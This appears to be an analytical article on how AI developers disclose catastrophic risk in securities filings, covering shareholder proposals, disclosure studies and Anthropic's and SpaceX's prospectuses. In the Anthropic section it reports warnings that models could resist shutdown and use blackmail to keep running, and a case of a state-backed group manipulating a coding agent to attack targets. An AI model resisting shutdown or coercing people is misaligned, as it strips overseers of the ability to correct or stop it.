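Shareholders who have owned enough shares for long enough can ask for a vote on a proposal at the annual meeting. The company prints the proposal in its proxy statement, which it sends out before the meeting, and the board usually adds its reasons for opposing it. The vote is normally advisory, so the board does not have to act on a proposal that passes. The AI proposals ask for separate reports, so a board could agree to one without changing the company's risk factors.

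The investment firm Arjuna Capital took up generative AI early, asking Microsoft at its December 2023 shareholder meeting for a report on AI-generated misinformation. It made similar proposals to Alphabet and Meta in 2024. It wanted the reports to cover risks to public welfare as well as to the company's finances, including third-party harm that Item 105 doesn't require companies to describe.

A shareholder proposal now asks Microsoft to report on how well it checks its customers, and on whether customers such as military entities misuse its AI and cloud services to violate human rights or the laws of war. More than 26 percent of votes supported the proposal in 2025, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement urging shareholders to back it again on December 8, 2026. A Catholic order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of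 Mary, leads the 56 shareholders behind this year's version. Together they own more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, compared with $80 million for last year's group.

Even a $300 million stake is about 0.01 percent of a company worth $3 trillion, so nearly all the support in 2025 came from investors who had not filed the proposal. But a vote for a human rights report is weak evidence of what those investors think of the 10-K. Some may want Microsoft to drop certain customers, and others may vote for more disclosure whenever they can.

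The proposal is also narrower than the misuse that AI safety researchers worry about. It concerns organisations that Microsoft has chosen to serve and could stop serving, which excludes a criminal who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison. Microsoft covers both problems in a single phrase in its July 10-K.

The other three proposals for the December meeting concern climate disclosure, data operations in conflict regions, and whether the same person should be both chairman and chief executive, according to AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026). Microsoft's board recommends voting against all four. None of the four, as AktienCheck describes them, concerns loss of control over AI or models that could help someone build a weapon.

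Voting results are harder to compare at Meta and Alphabet, where the founders hold shares with extra votes. If a founder with 60 percent of the votes opposes a proposal, it can't get more than 40 percent even if every other shareholder supports it. Supporters therefore often quote the percentage of outside investors' votes that went to a proposal. For example, Investor Advocates for Social Justice reports that 56 percent of outside investors voted for a human rights proposal at Palantir, a data analysis company.

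Shareholders may soon find it harder to make such requests. In September 2026 Paul Atkins, the SEC chairman, proposed ending the agency's oversight of shareholder proposals and leaving the matter to state officials. Critics say the change would sideline individual investors, religious groups and unions, according to CNA's *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). Microsoft has agreed to keep its existing ownership thresholds for another year at the request of Paul Chesser, a conservative activist. The process appears to have defenders across political lines, including Chesser's group and the nuns.

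### The case for describing only the company's losses

Companies can defend their present wording while accepting that AI might cause a disaster. If an attacker uses an AI model to shut down hospitals, the patients suffer first, and the developer's shareholders lose money when patients sue, regulators restrict the model and hospitals change suppliers. A warning about liability, regulation and demand covers those losses and similar losses from an attack on banks, so the company doesn't need to predict which disaster will happen.

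A list of possible disasters could even mislead investors, who might assume that a danger missing from it was less likely. They would also have more to read before reaching the warnings about power shortages and chip supplies, which are much more likely to affect next year's profit.

Broad wording does leave out an important connection between the risks, though. A catastrophe would bring liability, regulation and falling demand all at once, but a company that lists them separately gives the impression that they are independent. Shareholders can probably absorb a large fine one year and a lost product line three years later, but the two together, while customers are leaving, could do lasting damage. Readers can't work this out from the 10-K because the companies don't describe a single event that would cause all of these losses.

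### Shareholders who own the whole market

Many of the biggest shareholders in these companies are index funds and pension funds, which own small stakes in nearly every large company. They lose money when one company in their portfolio damages the others.

Suppose a cyberattack using a developer's model costs that developer $5 billion in settlements and costs other listed companies $200 billion in lost business. A fund that owns 1 percent of every listed company loses $50 million on its stake in the developer and $2 billion on its other holdings. A risk factor that follows Item 105 covers the first loss but not the second, which is forty times as large, even though the developer is better placed than anyone to warn the fund about it.

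This argument is strongest against a company whose own safety policy treats the disaster as plausible. Meta's framework covers a catastrophic outcome only if Meta considers it plausible, and Microsoft promises to pause development if it can't reduce a severe risk. Managers who have adopted such policies would find it awkward to tell shareholders that the subject is too remote to mention. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, made a similar point about Anthropic in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, calling the danger "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences" and unusual for a technology company.

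The legal objection is a good one, because Item 105 doesn't require a company to disclose risks to its investors' other holdings. If it did, a carmaker would have to estimate what its emissions cost farmers, and a bank what its failure would cost every other bank. Some investors would welcome that, but it would need a new rule. Under the current rule, the funds can fairly ask a developer to disclose only the harm that it would suffer itself in the disaster. That harm could still be large, and the companies have considered in their safety policies how such a disaster might begin.

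### Too speculative, and too long already

Other critics object to severe warnings altogether. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is, so a company would have to give either a made-up number or no number. Risk sections are already long, and another frightening paragraph would lengthen them without helping anyone decide what the shares are worth.

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether a possible event is material depends on its probability and magnitude together. If a disaster would destroy half the value of a $3 trillion company, the expected loss is the disaster's probability multiplied by $1.5 trillion.

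| Assumed probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | $150 million |
| 0.1 percent | $1.5 billion |
| 0.3 percent | $4.5 billion |
| 1 percent | $15 billion |

At a probability of 0.3 percent, the expected loss equals the charge Nvidia took on its H20 chips, which it disclosed in detail, but at 0.01 percent the expected loss is trivial for a company of that size. These probabilities are only illustrations, and courts don't apply the test as a formula. Still, people who agree about the law can disagree about the disclosure because they estimate the probability differently.

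The State of AI, a website, suggests that a warning about human extinction could be "either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi jokes that Anthropic's shares and bonds "perform identically" if AI kills everyone. The same is true of cash and government debt. Extinction gives investors no reason to choose one of these assets over another, so the risk may not be material.

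The joke works for extinction but not for smaller catastrophes. If an AI-assisted attack killed a thousand people, the stock market would open again, and the developer's shares would probably fall much further than a supermarket's. Most of the safety policies also describe events of this kind. The companies could reasonably leave extinction out of their 10-Ks and still have a good deal to explain about disasters that investors would survive.

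On the length of risk disclosures, Atkins recalled that the SEC originally wanted to hear what keeps managers awake. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, so by that standard Alphabet has more reason to include extinction risk in its risk factors than most of the risks it lists now.

### What the large studies count

Several groups have measured a big increase in companies' warnings about AI. That increase might have satisfied the critics if severe harm were just one of the many AI risks that companies warn about.

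The largest study is *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), from Maastricht University's Law and Tech Lab. Its researchers analysed more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies across five years, combining counts with a closer reading of the text. The share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4 percent in 2020 to more than 43 percent in 2024. Nearly all of that growth came after 2022. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* describes the 2024 figure as seven times the 2022 figure, which puts 2022 at about 6 percent.

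The Conference Board, a business research group, counted only companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. It worked with the data firm ESGAUGE and used 10-Ks available by August 15, 2025. The Autonomy Institute instead counted the companies that added to their AI wording.

| Study | Companies | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maastricht University | More than 7,000 that file 10-Ks | Mentions of AI risk | 4% in 2020; over 43% in 2024 |
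| Conference Board, to August 2025 | S&P 500 | AI disclosed as a material risk | 12% in 2023; 58% in 2024; 72% in 2025 |
| Conference Board, to December 2025 | S&P 500 | AI disclosed as a risk | 83% in 2025 |
| Autonomy Institute | 503 S&P 500 filings | New or deeper AI risk wording | 380 filings, or 76%, in 2025 |

The 72 percent figure comes from The Conference Board (2025), and the 2024 figure comes from Fortune (2025). The Conference Board's *Disclosure of AI Risks Surges from 12% to 83%* gives the later figure of 83 percent. Most large companies file their 10-Ks in January or February, so late filers can explain the 11-point rise after August only if nearly all of them added AI to their risk disclosures for the first time. The Board may also have changed how it counts.

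These numbers all measure whether companies mention AI risk, and a mention can be slight. According to Fortune, the Conference Board's definition of AI includes robotics and automation, so a manufacturer that warns about a faulty robot arm could count the same as Microsoft. The definition also affects comparisons with the Maastricht figures, although it isn't surprising that bigger companies warn about AI more often.

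The kinds of risk are more informative. The most common was damage to reputation, which 38 percent of S&P 500 companies cited, followed by cybersecurity at 20 percent. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance publication, lists failed projects and mistakes in consumer products among the possible causes of reputational damage. (It also misreports the rise in disclosure since 2023 as "nearly 12 percent", when 12 percent was the starting level.) These risks are the worries of companies that buy AI. A bank using a chatbot has little reason to discuss whether the underlying model could escape its developer's control, so the index-wide figures are a poor standard for judging the few companies that build such models.

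The Maastricht researchers concluded that many disclosures remain generic or give few details of how the company reduces the risk. This partly supports both sides. Critics of long filings are right that the filings already contain a lot of AI wording of doubtful value. But that wording is poor because it is vague, and a specific account of a severe danger would improve on it. Since 83 percent of large companies warn about AI, the warning alone no longer helps an investor tell them apart.

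Boards may also lack the knowledge to write better disclosures. The Conference Board's later report found that 51 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed technology skills among their directors, but under 3 percent disclosed AI expertise. Directors without that expertise have to rely on engineers to judge which dangers are serious and on lawyers to judge which are material.

### Anthropic names the danger

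A company going public files a Form S-1, which contains the prospectus. Item 105 applies to the risk factors in an S-1 just as it does to those in a 10-K. If the rule prevented companies from describing catastrophic harm in a 10-K, it would also prevent an AI developer from describing it in an S-1.

Commentators were guessing how lawyers would describe catastrophic AI risk before any AI developer had published a prospectus that tested their guesses. Semafor's September 2026 column *How do you price the end of the world?* offered satirical risk factors, including one with a "Calamity Calibration Committee" on the board. The State of AI predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophe in terms of regulatory exposure, reputational damage and liability.

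Although Anthropic did some translating, it also told investors that AI systems pose catastrophic or existential risks, particularly if people misuse or weaponise them or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy. It warned of loss of control in the strict sense, saying that models could "resist shutdown" and even use "blackmail" to persuade people to keep them running, according to CBS News.

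Anthropic also said that because it uses its own models to develop new ones, such a flaw in one model could pass into the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate". New models might also arrive faster than the company could test them. In their safety policies, Google DeepMind and Amazon treat automated AI research as a danger for much the same reason.

Anthropic wrote that people might use AI to conduct cyberattacks or "to design biological weapons", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). It also described a real case from September 2025, when it detected what it called a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating its Claude Code tool to try to infiltrate about 30 targets, with a few successes. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also told investors its safeguards might fail and that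 it might misjudge which abilities to restrict. Meta had already warned about cyberattacks using its models, but it gave no example and didn't mention weapons.

Anthropic's warnings still end with the company's own losses. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that inadequate safety measures could lead to incidents, "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". Item 105 required Anthropic to connect the harm to its own losses, but the company could do so without hiding the harm. The rule therefore doesn't explain why the five listed companies are so vague.

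Zvi, who read Anthropic's prospectus closely, complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company plays down the danger to sound normal. The passive voice matters because an investor can read about systems that someone might misuse or allow to act alone without learning that Anthropic is building those systems and plans to make them more autonomous. Whether a filing says enough also depends on the reader. Someone who thinks the danger is the most important fact about Anthropic will find its wording timid, even though the same wording would be startling in a Microsoft 10-K.

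Length is a problem in Anthropic's filing too. Its risk factors take up 93 of 335 pages and cover staff retention, chip supplies and data centres as well as existential risks. An investor could easily miss the existential risks, although in this case newspapers put them in their headlines.

### Why a prospectus may be franker than a 10-K

The comparison with Anthropic has limits because a company has more to gain from warning about everything before it goes public. Buyers who sue over a misleading prospectus have an easier case than those who sue over a 10-K, since Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 doesn't require them to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks before going public.

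Anthropic is also almost entirely an AI developer, while Microsoft sells office software and Amazon runs warehouses. An accident that bankrupted Anthropic might cost Amazon a few percent of its value. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also publicly warned that AI agents might soon be able to take over the entire internet, so leaving the subject out of a prospectus would have exposed the company to a lawsuit.

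These differences justify shorter warnings in larger companies' 10-Ks, but not really the choice of not naming the danger at all, particularly at Meta, which has told investors it is pursuing "superintelligence" and whose safety policy defines loss of control more explicitly than the other companies' policies do.

Anthropic's filing has not yet shown whether frank warnings scare buyers away, as companies may fear. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in the week before the filing, according to *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026), but they did so after hearing financial details at a company event.

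### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, took a very different approach from Anthropic in the prospectus it filed on May 20 (*Form S-1*, 2026). The table compares Anthropic's warnings, as the press quoted or summarised them, with the risk factor on AI products and the social network X on pages 31 to 33 of SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the prospectus. The words "catastrophic", "existential", "weapons" and "autonomous" do not appear in that risk factor.

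| | Anthropic, filed October 26, 2026 | SpaceX, pages 31 to 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed output | Dangerous misinformation | Misinformation, bias, toxicity, "sycophancy" |
| Misuse | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud, violence | "misuse of our AI products, such as Grok", mainly to make sexual images |
| Autonomous action | Harmful actions "independently and at scale" | Not named; "AI deception" could include it |
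| Loss of control | Models that "resist shutdown" | Not named; only the same phrase could include it |
| Catastrophic harm | "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Not named |

SpaceX is specific about harm that has already led to legal trouble. It tells investors that authorities are investigating allegations that people used its AI to create explicit images without consent, including sexualised images of children. It also says it has lost access to certain markets in the past. It links the danger to features it sells, such as a "Spicy" image mode and an "Unhinged" voice mode. But it includes "AI deception" in a long list without explaining the term, which could mean a model that lies to its operators or a fake video made by a scammer.

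The prospectus uses the phrase "loss of control" on page 37, in reference to rockets. SpaceX warns that its reusable vehicles will fly over populated areas and that a failure could cause "human fatalities", then describes the lawsuits and damage to its reputation that might follow. The lawyers who drafted the prospectus were therefore willing to mention deaths among the public before the company's losses. That warning is less speculative than one about AI, because rockets have a long record of exploding.

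Even SOC Investment Group, which accused SpaceX of leaving things out, had other priorities. Its letter about xAI raised the accounting question of testing xAI's assets for impairment, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*.

OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026, so investors can't yet read its risk factors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would not go public this year. He cited safety concerns and called even a 10 percent risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". OpenAI's lawyers will have to decide how much of that to include in the prospectus. Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, will then have to decide whether to disclose something similar in its own 10-K.

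### A customer's danger becomes a supplier's risk

Anthropic's prospectus is also more directly relevant to the five companies because several depend on Anthropic for revenue. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Zvi, reported that Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's. Amazon also holds a large stake in Anthropic.

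An AI accident could hurt Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft even if it involved none of their products. Anthropic warns that a serious incident with any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" against the whole industry. If a government then stopped Anthropic from selling its best model, its revenue would fall while its computing bills stayed the same. Anthropic tells investors that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default. A default would leave its suppliers, including these three companies, waiting for payment.

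Alphabet's 10-K partly covers this outcome with its warning about spare capacity after a customer defaults. This is the strongest case for broad wording, because the warning applies whatever caused the default. But Alphabet's shareholders would have to read Anthropic's prospectus to learn that the cause could be an AI accident.
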